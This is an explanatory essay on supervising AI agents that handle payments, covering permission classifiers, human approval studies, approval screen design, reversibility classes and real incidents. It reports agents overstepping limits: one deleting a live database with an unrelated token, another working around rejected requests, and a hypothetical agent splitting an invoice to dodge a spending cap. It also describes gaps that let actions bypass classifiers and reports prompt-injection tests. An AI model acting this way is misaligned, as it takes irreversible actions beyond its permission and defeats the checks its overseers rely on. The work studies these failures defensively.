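Some lessons from auto mode carry over well to finance. Finance departments already have written rules on who may spend how much and which accounts they may pay, and can give these rules to both models. They can also copy the order of the checks, applying fixed rules first, then using a model for the remaining cases and blocking the action if the model gives no answer.

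Automatic checks have to cover every way the AI system can bring about a result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Counting those edits, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. A payment system would have the same weakness if it checked every payment but let the AI system edit suppliers' files without checks.

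The comparison between coding and payments is weaker when something goes wrong. Anthropic leaves edits in the project folder unchecked partly because programmers can review them in version control and restore earlier versions, which isn't possible with a bank transfer. Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks also protects a payment system less, because a single fraudulent payment that passes the check doesn't trigger the return.

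Letting the agent continue after a block is also riskier when it handles money. A coding agent often finds a safer way to finish the job, and Anthropic instructs it not to work around the block. If a payment system ignored a similar instruction, it could get past a $25,000 limit per payment by splitting the invoice into two payments of $24,100. The manufacturer would also need a limit on the total paid per invoice or supplier.

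Results from tests against attackers apply only partly here. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read, some of them meant to cause financial fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, according to Anthropic. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves accounted for most of the protection. The email in the invoice example also needs no hidden instructions. It makes a false but ordinary business request, which a check for attempts to hijack the AI system may not flag.

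## Do reviewers catch bad actions?

A reviewer can phone the supplier, which neither a fixed limit nor a second model can do. But the reviewer will call only if they open the pending record, notice the new account number and doubt it. Someone who has approved forty good invoices that morning may click "approve" without doing any of this. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

In experiments published in 2026, people stopped from about one in seven to three in four bad actions. None of the experiments took place in an accounts department, so they are a poor guide to how well a finance team would do. They are more useful for learning what helps a reviewer notice a bad action.

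### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer without running the command.

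The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught six. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

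If an objection from either the testers or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). A company that puts a reviewer behind a good classifier therefore shouldn't expect the reviewer to catch many of the bad commands the classifier misses.

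Letting a reviewer overrule the classifier could make things worse, since the testers approved 800 commands that it would have blocked. But they hadn't seen its objections, and a warning might have changed some of their decisions. They also had little information beyond the session itself. A reviewer who phones the supplier learns something the classifier doesn't know, so they might add much more to the check on the $48,200 payment.

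The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six, so tiredness during the session can't be the main reason they approved so many. They may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

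Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier would have blocked. Willison, an independent programmer, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

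### How programmers answer everyday prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. They may still be reviewing carefully, since a careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. By contrast, when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them probably just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions. But it does show that users will say no when they have something substantial to judge.

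Many users have also switched off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not a controlled experiment, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages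 also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions cause harm.

Programmers' own accounts help explain the approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
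|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more access | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

One interviewee said that reading each request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver work and reading nothing. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they read. Careful reading also doesn't help someone who can't tell what a command will do.

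The survey suggests that people focus on requests that look risky. That is a sensible way to get through a long queue, but a fraudulent invoice can look routine. If the screen shows only "Pay supplier invoice, $48,200", the reviewer can't tell that this request needs a closer look.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

The 113 people in Yan's experiment, none of whom worked in the software industry, did much better than the testers. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the 18 actions it proposed were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

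One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. A third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action (34 people) | Model allows or asks (44) | Own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
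| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved each action blocked more overreach than those who wrote rules, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the second and third groups was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

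The rules did badly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let through 15, and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

Some participants approved things they had earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked what the assistant should do in eight sample situations. When participants had answered "never" but then set the matching rule to "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases. The study can't show why, but people with rules may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risky cases. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much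 protection they provide.

In the second group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the person, who approved 46.1% of them, so the result does not show a failure of the model. Blocking every action the model flagged as doubtful would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three actions the person wanted, including the airport ride.

"Overreach" covers some fairly harmless actions, which makes the participants look less careful than they were. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group approved 32% of the overreach instead of 40%. Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others, but the result was similar when those people were excluded. None of the participants risked losing real money or data.

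For the manufacturer, the rule "ask about changed bank details" would have the same weakness as most of the participants' rules, because it relies on the judgment of whoever is on duty. A stronger rule would be "never pay a changed account until someone has recorded a call to the number on file". The payment service can enforce this in its commit check, so the reviewer no longer has to decide whether a call is necessary.

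### What more evidence does

Reviewers also do better when they can see why an action is bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the source of the earlier auditor example, tested this with 80 volunteers. Each used one of four approval screens to judge six legitimate and six malicious requests involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

The first screen had a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it picked out the steps that mattered and stated their combined effect. In the auditor example, the user's instruction to send only totals appeared above a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving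 would send it to the auditor. The screen didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to notice that it conflicted with the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
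| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence, and the gain from organisation alone was uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People were also about five seconds faster with the organised screen, which is a reason to prefer it even if it doesn't prevent more mistakes.

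It also made no difference in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

Reviewers who see better evidence also refuse more good actions. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 payments, ten of them bad. At the rates in the table, moving from the short description to the organised screen would stop about three more bad payments and nearly 600 more good ones. That could be worthwhile if each payment is for $48,200, but not if each is a $30 refund. A real company's figures would probably differ, because the volunteers saw a malicious request half the time and so had good reason to be suspicious.

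### Reviewers who feel sure

Reviewers who miss a mistake usually don't know it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

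Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had fixed the fault. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so a company can't improve its reviews just by making people wait before they click. Mouse movements and typing speed didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so a log full of clicks is weak evidence that a reviewer did the job. People who fixed the fault spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

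Skill in the work mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, a clerk who knows the suppliers and has seen payment fraud may be a better reviewer than a colleague who uses AI tools every day.

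A clear layout can also falsely reassure users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart, but the cart had only two.

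The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the invoice example shows how this could be dangerous. The steps "Matched invoice to order, verified amount, updated bank details from supplier's email" sound like careful work even though the third one is the fraud.

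### Approvals in reports of real damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. The reports include confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses found before they did damage. Of the incidents and attacks whose recoverability was known, 40% caused harm that could not be fully repaired.

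Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. A few reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, since frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Public reports show how approval fails but not how often, because nobody files a report when a reviewer stops a bad command.

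The main complaint about approval prompts is that they show a command but not its effect. A user who asks an agent to replace one word in a file may have to approve several lines of code. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because approving "run setup" authorises whatever the setup file contains.

Like Cordon, the file system they built keeps an agent's changes in a separate copy, but it lists the changed files and leaves the decision to the user. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same either way.

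In 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. The agent saw the list of changed files and undid the damage itself in eight of them, but accepted it as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied a program to another folder and then deleted the original. The system held those changes for a person to review, but a program played the user, so the tests don't show whether a real reviewer would have objected.

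### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they gave reviewers very different jobs:

| Study | How common bad actions were | What people saw | Whose property was at stake | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | A command | A test project | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in two of six tasks | Code that had passed its checks | A test project | 39% |
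| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short description | Half of requests | One line about the action | An invented user's | 45.0% |
| Yan, each action approved | 7 of 18 actions | A plain description | Their own, in a simulation | 59.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, organised evidence | Half of requests | Instructions, history and combined effect | An invented user's | 75.8% |

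Rarity probably accounts for part of the difference. Psychologists have studied its effect on visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30% to 40% or more when they were rare. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as untrained people.

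People who search for rare targets can still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as when targets are common. They mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, and some also stop looking sooner. If the same thing happens with payments, a reviewer who has seen a thousand good invoices may notice the new account number and assume there is an innocent reason, as there usually is. But a phone call takes a few minutes and a mistake could cost $48,200, so the reviewer should call anyway.

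Approving a payment differs from visual search, and nobody has run the same approval experiment at several rates of fraud. Rarity also can't be the only reason reviewers miss bad actions, because people left most of the hidden faults in place in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, where such faults were common. The approval-screen experiment is the clearest evidence that what people see matters, because unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2% while the share of malicious requests stayed at half.

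No study varied ownership alone, so its effect is harder to judge. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they check requests more carefully at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. Anthropic's testers worked in an isolated environment, so some may have reasoned that a dangerous command couldn't hurt anyone. If so, 13.6% would be too pessimistic an estimate for a clerk who has a spending limit and whose name is on the record. But fraudulent invoices are probably much rarer in the clerk's queue than bad actions were in these studies, and they don't look clearly dangerous.

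The number of requests matters too, and it is the easiest of these conditions for a company to change. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* compares a system that asks its reviewer five questions a day with one that asks five hundred, and treats attention as something each question uses up. This is a mathematical model, not an experiment with people, but Anthropic's figures for long sessions are consistent with it.

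### What the reviewer should see

The evidence supports a screen that leads with the effect of the payment and the reason for doubt. For the invoice, it could look like this:

```
PAY $48,200.00 TO A NEW ACCOUNT

New account:      ending 7730   (from an email, 3 March)   [open email]
Account on file:  ending 2094   (used for 31 payments)     [open history]

Company rule:     Phone the supplier on the number on file
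                  before paying a new account.

If you approve:   1. $48,200.00 goes to the account ending 7730.
                  2. Future payments to this supplier go there too.

The invoice amount has been checked and matches the order, but the ownership of the new account has not been checked. If the account is the wrong one, the bank may not be able to get the money back.

[Start phone check]   [Reject payment]   [Reject and block account]
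[Approve: available after the phone check]

AI system's explanation   [show]
```

The top of the screen describes what will happen in plain words, as in Yan's experiment, rather than as a command or a list of database fields. The company's rule appears beside the facts it applies to, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends both, and also recommends linking each statement to the evidence behind it. The summary of consequences can be wrong, and these links give the reviewer a quick way to check it.

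The screen also shows the effect on future payments, because approving the current payment changes the supplier's file. When several steps lead to a payment, the screen should list them in order so that the reviewer notices if the AI system also added the supplier and approved the invoice.

The "Not checked" line is there because of the hidden faults that passed automatic checks. A reviewer who sees a green tick next to "Invoice verified" might think someone has verified the account as well. For the same reason, the AI system's explanation comes last and stays closed until the reviewer asks for it. Some reviewers will want it, and it may contain a useful detail.

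Salerno and colleagues recommend telling people whether an action can be undone, since their interviewees already try to work this out for themselves. They also suggest separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. One interviewee had turned down several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. For example, "Reject payment" stops only that payment, so the AI system might then propose two smaller ones, while "Reject and block account" rules out any payment to the account ending 7730.

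This screen would be excessive for a routine invoice. If every record has a warning, reviewers will soon learn to ignore the warnings. An invoice from a known supplier with an unchanged account might need only three lines of text, or no reviewer.

Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals for the same recipient and ask the user to confirm a narrow rule that lets similar payments skip review. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than a considered choice. A company that tests a proposed rule on old invoices should therefore also check how carefully people approved them. If a clerk spent four seconds on each of 200 payments, the approvals are not evidence that the payments were safe.

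### Adding known bad payments to the queue

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so in many countries screening machines add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The screener learns immediately that the image was a test, and anyone whose monthly score falls too low has to take more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary pictures, one in ten of which had a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 pictures that all had a T, and told the students afterwards what they had found or missed. Students in this version found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, with hardly any false alarms.

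In later experiments, however, when people searched for both a T and an O, the test pictures helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. The benefit seems to come from making a particular target feel common, not from the feedback alone. For payments, this suggests that test records with misspelled supplier names wouldn't teach reviewers to notice a changed bank account. The tests would have to copy the frauds the company fears, and change as those frauds change.

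Alertness may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, the difference is a reason to spread test records through the week instead of running one training day a year.

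The payment service must recognise a test record and refuse to pay it, even if a reviewer approves it. The reviewer's screen must not show that the record is a test. If the reviewer clicks "Start phone check", the system should reveal the test before anyone calls a real supplier about an invented invoice. Reviewers should know that the company uses tests, and if they miss one, someone should talk with them about what they overlooked. If a miss leads straight to punishment, they may protect themselves by rejecting good payments.

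The added work depends on how many tests a company needs, which nobody has established for payments. The students saw one test picture for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, a clerk who reviews 100 invoices a day would have 20 extra records, which would take 40 minutes at two minutes each. A company would probably start with far fewer tests and see whether its reviewers improve.

Even a few tests a week would let the company estimate how many bad payments its reviewers stop, which it can't do from approval rates or confidence. It can run the same records through its automatic checks and fill in the same table as for Anthropic's testers. If the reviewers catch hardly anything that the checks miss, the company could send them fewer records with better evidence, or give them time to phone suppliers.

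## Can a mistaken action be undone?

Reviewers and automatic checks both let some bad payments through, so a company needs to know what it can correct. It may be able to restore its own data, such as the old account number in the supplier's file. That doesn't reverse the effect outside the company, where a stranger now has the $48,200. Even if the company can reverse both, it may not have the legal right to do so.

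### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
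| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it alone, and nobody outside the organization may have seen, received or acted on the change. Changing the account number in a supplier's file can meet all three at first, but it fails the third once the company pays an invoice using the new number.

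If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class, so a tool that updates the supplier's file and pays the invoice gets the same class as the payment. A tool that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. People assign each tool's class in advance, whereas POLAR searches for a way to undo the action each time the agent acts.

### Four financial and legal actions

By these definitions, four common actions would fall into the following classes:

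| Mistaken action | The company's data | The outside effect | The right to reverse it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the company's own ledger | A reversing entry corrects the balance | None, unless an outsider has relied on the figures | The company has it | R2 |
| Card refund | The shop can correct its sales records | The customer has the money | The customer generally has to agree to pay again | R3 |
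| Bank transfer to an outsider | A reversing entry corrects the ledger | The recipient's bank has to return the money | The law and network rules limit it | R3, or R4 once the money is gone |
| Claim denial sent by letter | Staff can reopen the claim | The household has read the letter and may have acted on it | The insurer can withdraw its refusal | R4 |

A reversing entry restores the balance, but both entries stay on record, so the ledger entry may not be R1 even though only the company sees it. If the rating depends on what the AI system can reverse by itself, the entry moves up to R3, because a person has to approve the reversal.

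A shop that charges a customer's card by mistake can refund the money itself, perhaps for a small fee, which makes the charge R2. A mistaken refund is harder to recover because the customer has to cooperate. If the refund is only $30, the shop may sensibly accept the loss.

Under US law on bank transfers, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a sender can cancel a payment order that a bank has accepted only if the bank agrees or the payment network's rules allow it. If that bank has already sent its own order to the next bank, the cancellation works only if it cancels that order too. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, it can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes by the sender. In the West Virginia Legislature's version, a sender whose bank agrees to cancel is normally liable for the bank's loss and expenses, even if the cancellation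 fails.

The denial letter is R4 because Waghmare and Sufi treat any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible. Like POLAR's score, the classes don't account for how much damage an action does, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer them as a substitute for rules on severity or authority.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were higher. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools labelled R1, of which Sufi kept one in R1 and moved 30 to a higher class.

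This was not an independent check, so it doesn't establish which label was right, but it suggests that companies should test the "restorable" label most carefully. Sufi left two tools that handle money through Stripe unrated because there was too little evidence about how they work. One sets up a payment recipient and the other converts currency.

Tool makers can also label their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. These labels have no equivalent of R2, so they don't separate a charge that the shop can refund from a deletion that nobody can reverse. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, 118 of 481 tools received a different class than in the draft.

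### Restoring an old copy can erase later work

A saved copy contains the company's data as it was before the mistake. It doesn't contain any correct work that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited, using three ways to recover:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
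| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Leaves the file for a person to decide |

The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's edit from later ones. Each result was the same for all four files. If the software couldn't save a copy first, it did not apply the agent's edit.

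In Git, a version tracker, the documented undo command worked after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). But when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. The command also failed when the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, because it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

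In SQLite, a widely used database, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its starting point would have reported a perfect recovery.

Another test in SQLite changed existing data. The database's own rollback command did nothing, because the change had already taken effect. What worked was to save the old value first and write it back on one condition. For the supplier's file, the correction could look like this:

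```
update suppliers
set    account = saved_old_account
where  id      = this_supplier
and    account = account_from_the_email
```

An undo command can restore the old account number only if the field still holds the mistaken one. It changes no other field, so a phone number that a clerk has since updated stays as it is. If a colleague has already entered a third account number, the command changes nothing, so a person can review the record.

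How much a company can recover may also depend on the software it uses. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If an agent closed a claims handler's tab by mistake, a half-written note could therefore be recoverable on one computer but not on another.

These were small, chosen cases with one change at a time, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Such a failure could be serious for payments. Suppose the manufacturer restores last night's copy of its payment records to remove one fraudulent payment. The copy also lacks the day's 300 genuine payments, which the bank has already made. The AI system would find 300 invoices that appear unpaid and might pay them again.

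### Whether the classes catch more harmful actions

A company could also use the classes to decide when an agent has to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on recordings of 2,158 test runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, the test designers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the 47.

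The researchers' software would have paused all 29 actions. A simpler rule, based only on whether an action reads or writes, would have paused 18. The other 11 all came from tasks in a workplace chat program and depended on how the researchers treated visits to web pages. An agent that has read private data can leak it by opening a web address that contains the data, so the software counts a visit to an unapproved address as irreversible once the agent has read anything. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the software would have paused only 18 actions.

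The classes didn't reduce the number of approval prompts. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, there would have been 1,904 prompts with the software and 1,895 under the simpler rule, or about 1.6 per run in both cases.

In the banking tasks, each rule would have paused all six identifiable harmful actions and triggered a review request eight times in 16 ordinary runs. Six is a small sample, and a replay can't show whether a reviewer would have rejected the paused actions. Still, a finance team would probably gain more from using the classes to plan recovery than to decide when to request review.

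### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The volume contained the live database, and one command deleted it in nine seconds.

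Railway kept each volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so these disappeared too. The newest copy that Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was also still billing businesses that had signed up recently, although they had no account in the restored database.

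Railway then recovered the missing data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

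Recovery therefore depended on a copy that the agent's token couldn't reach, and on finding someone who knew about it and could restore it. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether Railway had a backup (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, without mentioning disaster backups. That data may also have been recoverable, but the exchange doesn't show whether it was.

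Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both methods and delayed the deletion of backups. A company that relies on an undo window should check that it covers every method of taking an action, especially those its AI system can use.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. On either account, PocketOS had a token with far more power than its task needed.

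Recovering the data didn't undo the harm to PocketOS's customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. A second restoration, using the recovered data, would also have erased any bookings the companies had entered in the old copy that weekend, unless those bookings were merged with the recovered data.

### When a rollback breaks a contract

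The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange operator that could easily restore its data but had no right to. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The offers dwindled over six days. With so few left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

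B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it had too little market information to set one. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. With no person involved, the two programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange, Quoine, credited B2C2 with about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and restored the balances, and B2C2 sued.

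Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. Under the exchange's terms, once it had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this applied only to its users, but the court found that it applied to Quoine as well.

Quoine also relied on a risk statement on its website, which allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court decided that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without alerting users to a new term. Even if it had been, it would not have applied, because it covered prices caused by a system error and both programs had worked as designed. The court also refused to add an unwritten power to reverse trades after a technical failure, since that would have contradicted the word "irreversible".

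Quoine's last main argument was that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority replied that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. It also found that B2C2's programmer had neither foreseen such an error nor set out to exploit one. Looking at what the programmer knew suited software that always gives the same output for the same input, but it would be harder to do for a language model, whose developer can't predict each answer.

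The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand. He thought any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return it, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later. Reversing the trades in Quoine's database also did not undo all their effects. Before the reversal, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Outsiders had therefore acted on the change, so the trades no longer met the third requirement for R1.

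An exchange can reserve the right to cancel trades before any mistake occurs. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades worth an estimated $12 billion after an extreme jump in the price. Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024) reports that the traders who sued lost in the English courts. *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the traders' rights were subject to the exchange's power to cancel. The court also found that the law required the exchange to have such a power, according to City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024). Quoine's contract gave it no such power, and its terms weighed against cancellation.

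A business that lets an AI system deal with customers should establish its right to reverse the system's mistakes before one happens. An online shop can state in its terms when it may cancel a mistaken order or reclaim a mistaken refund, and tell customers when those terms change. Reversals that favour the customer rarely cause a dispute, since a household won't object if its insurer withdraws a denial. But if the AI system approves a claim by mistake and the household receives the approval, a clerk who simply changes the status back to "denied" may be breaking a promise.

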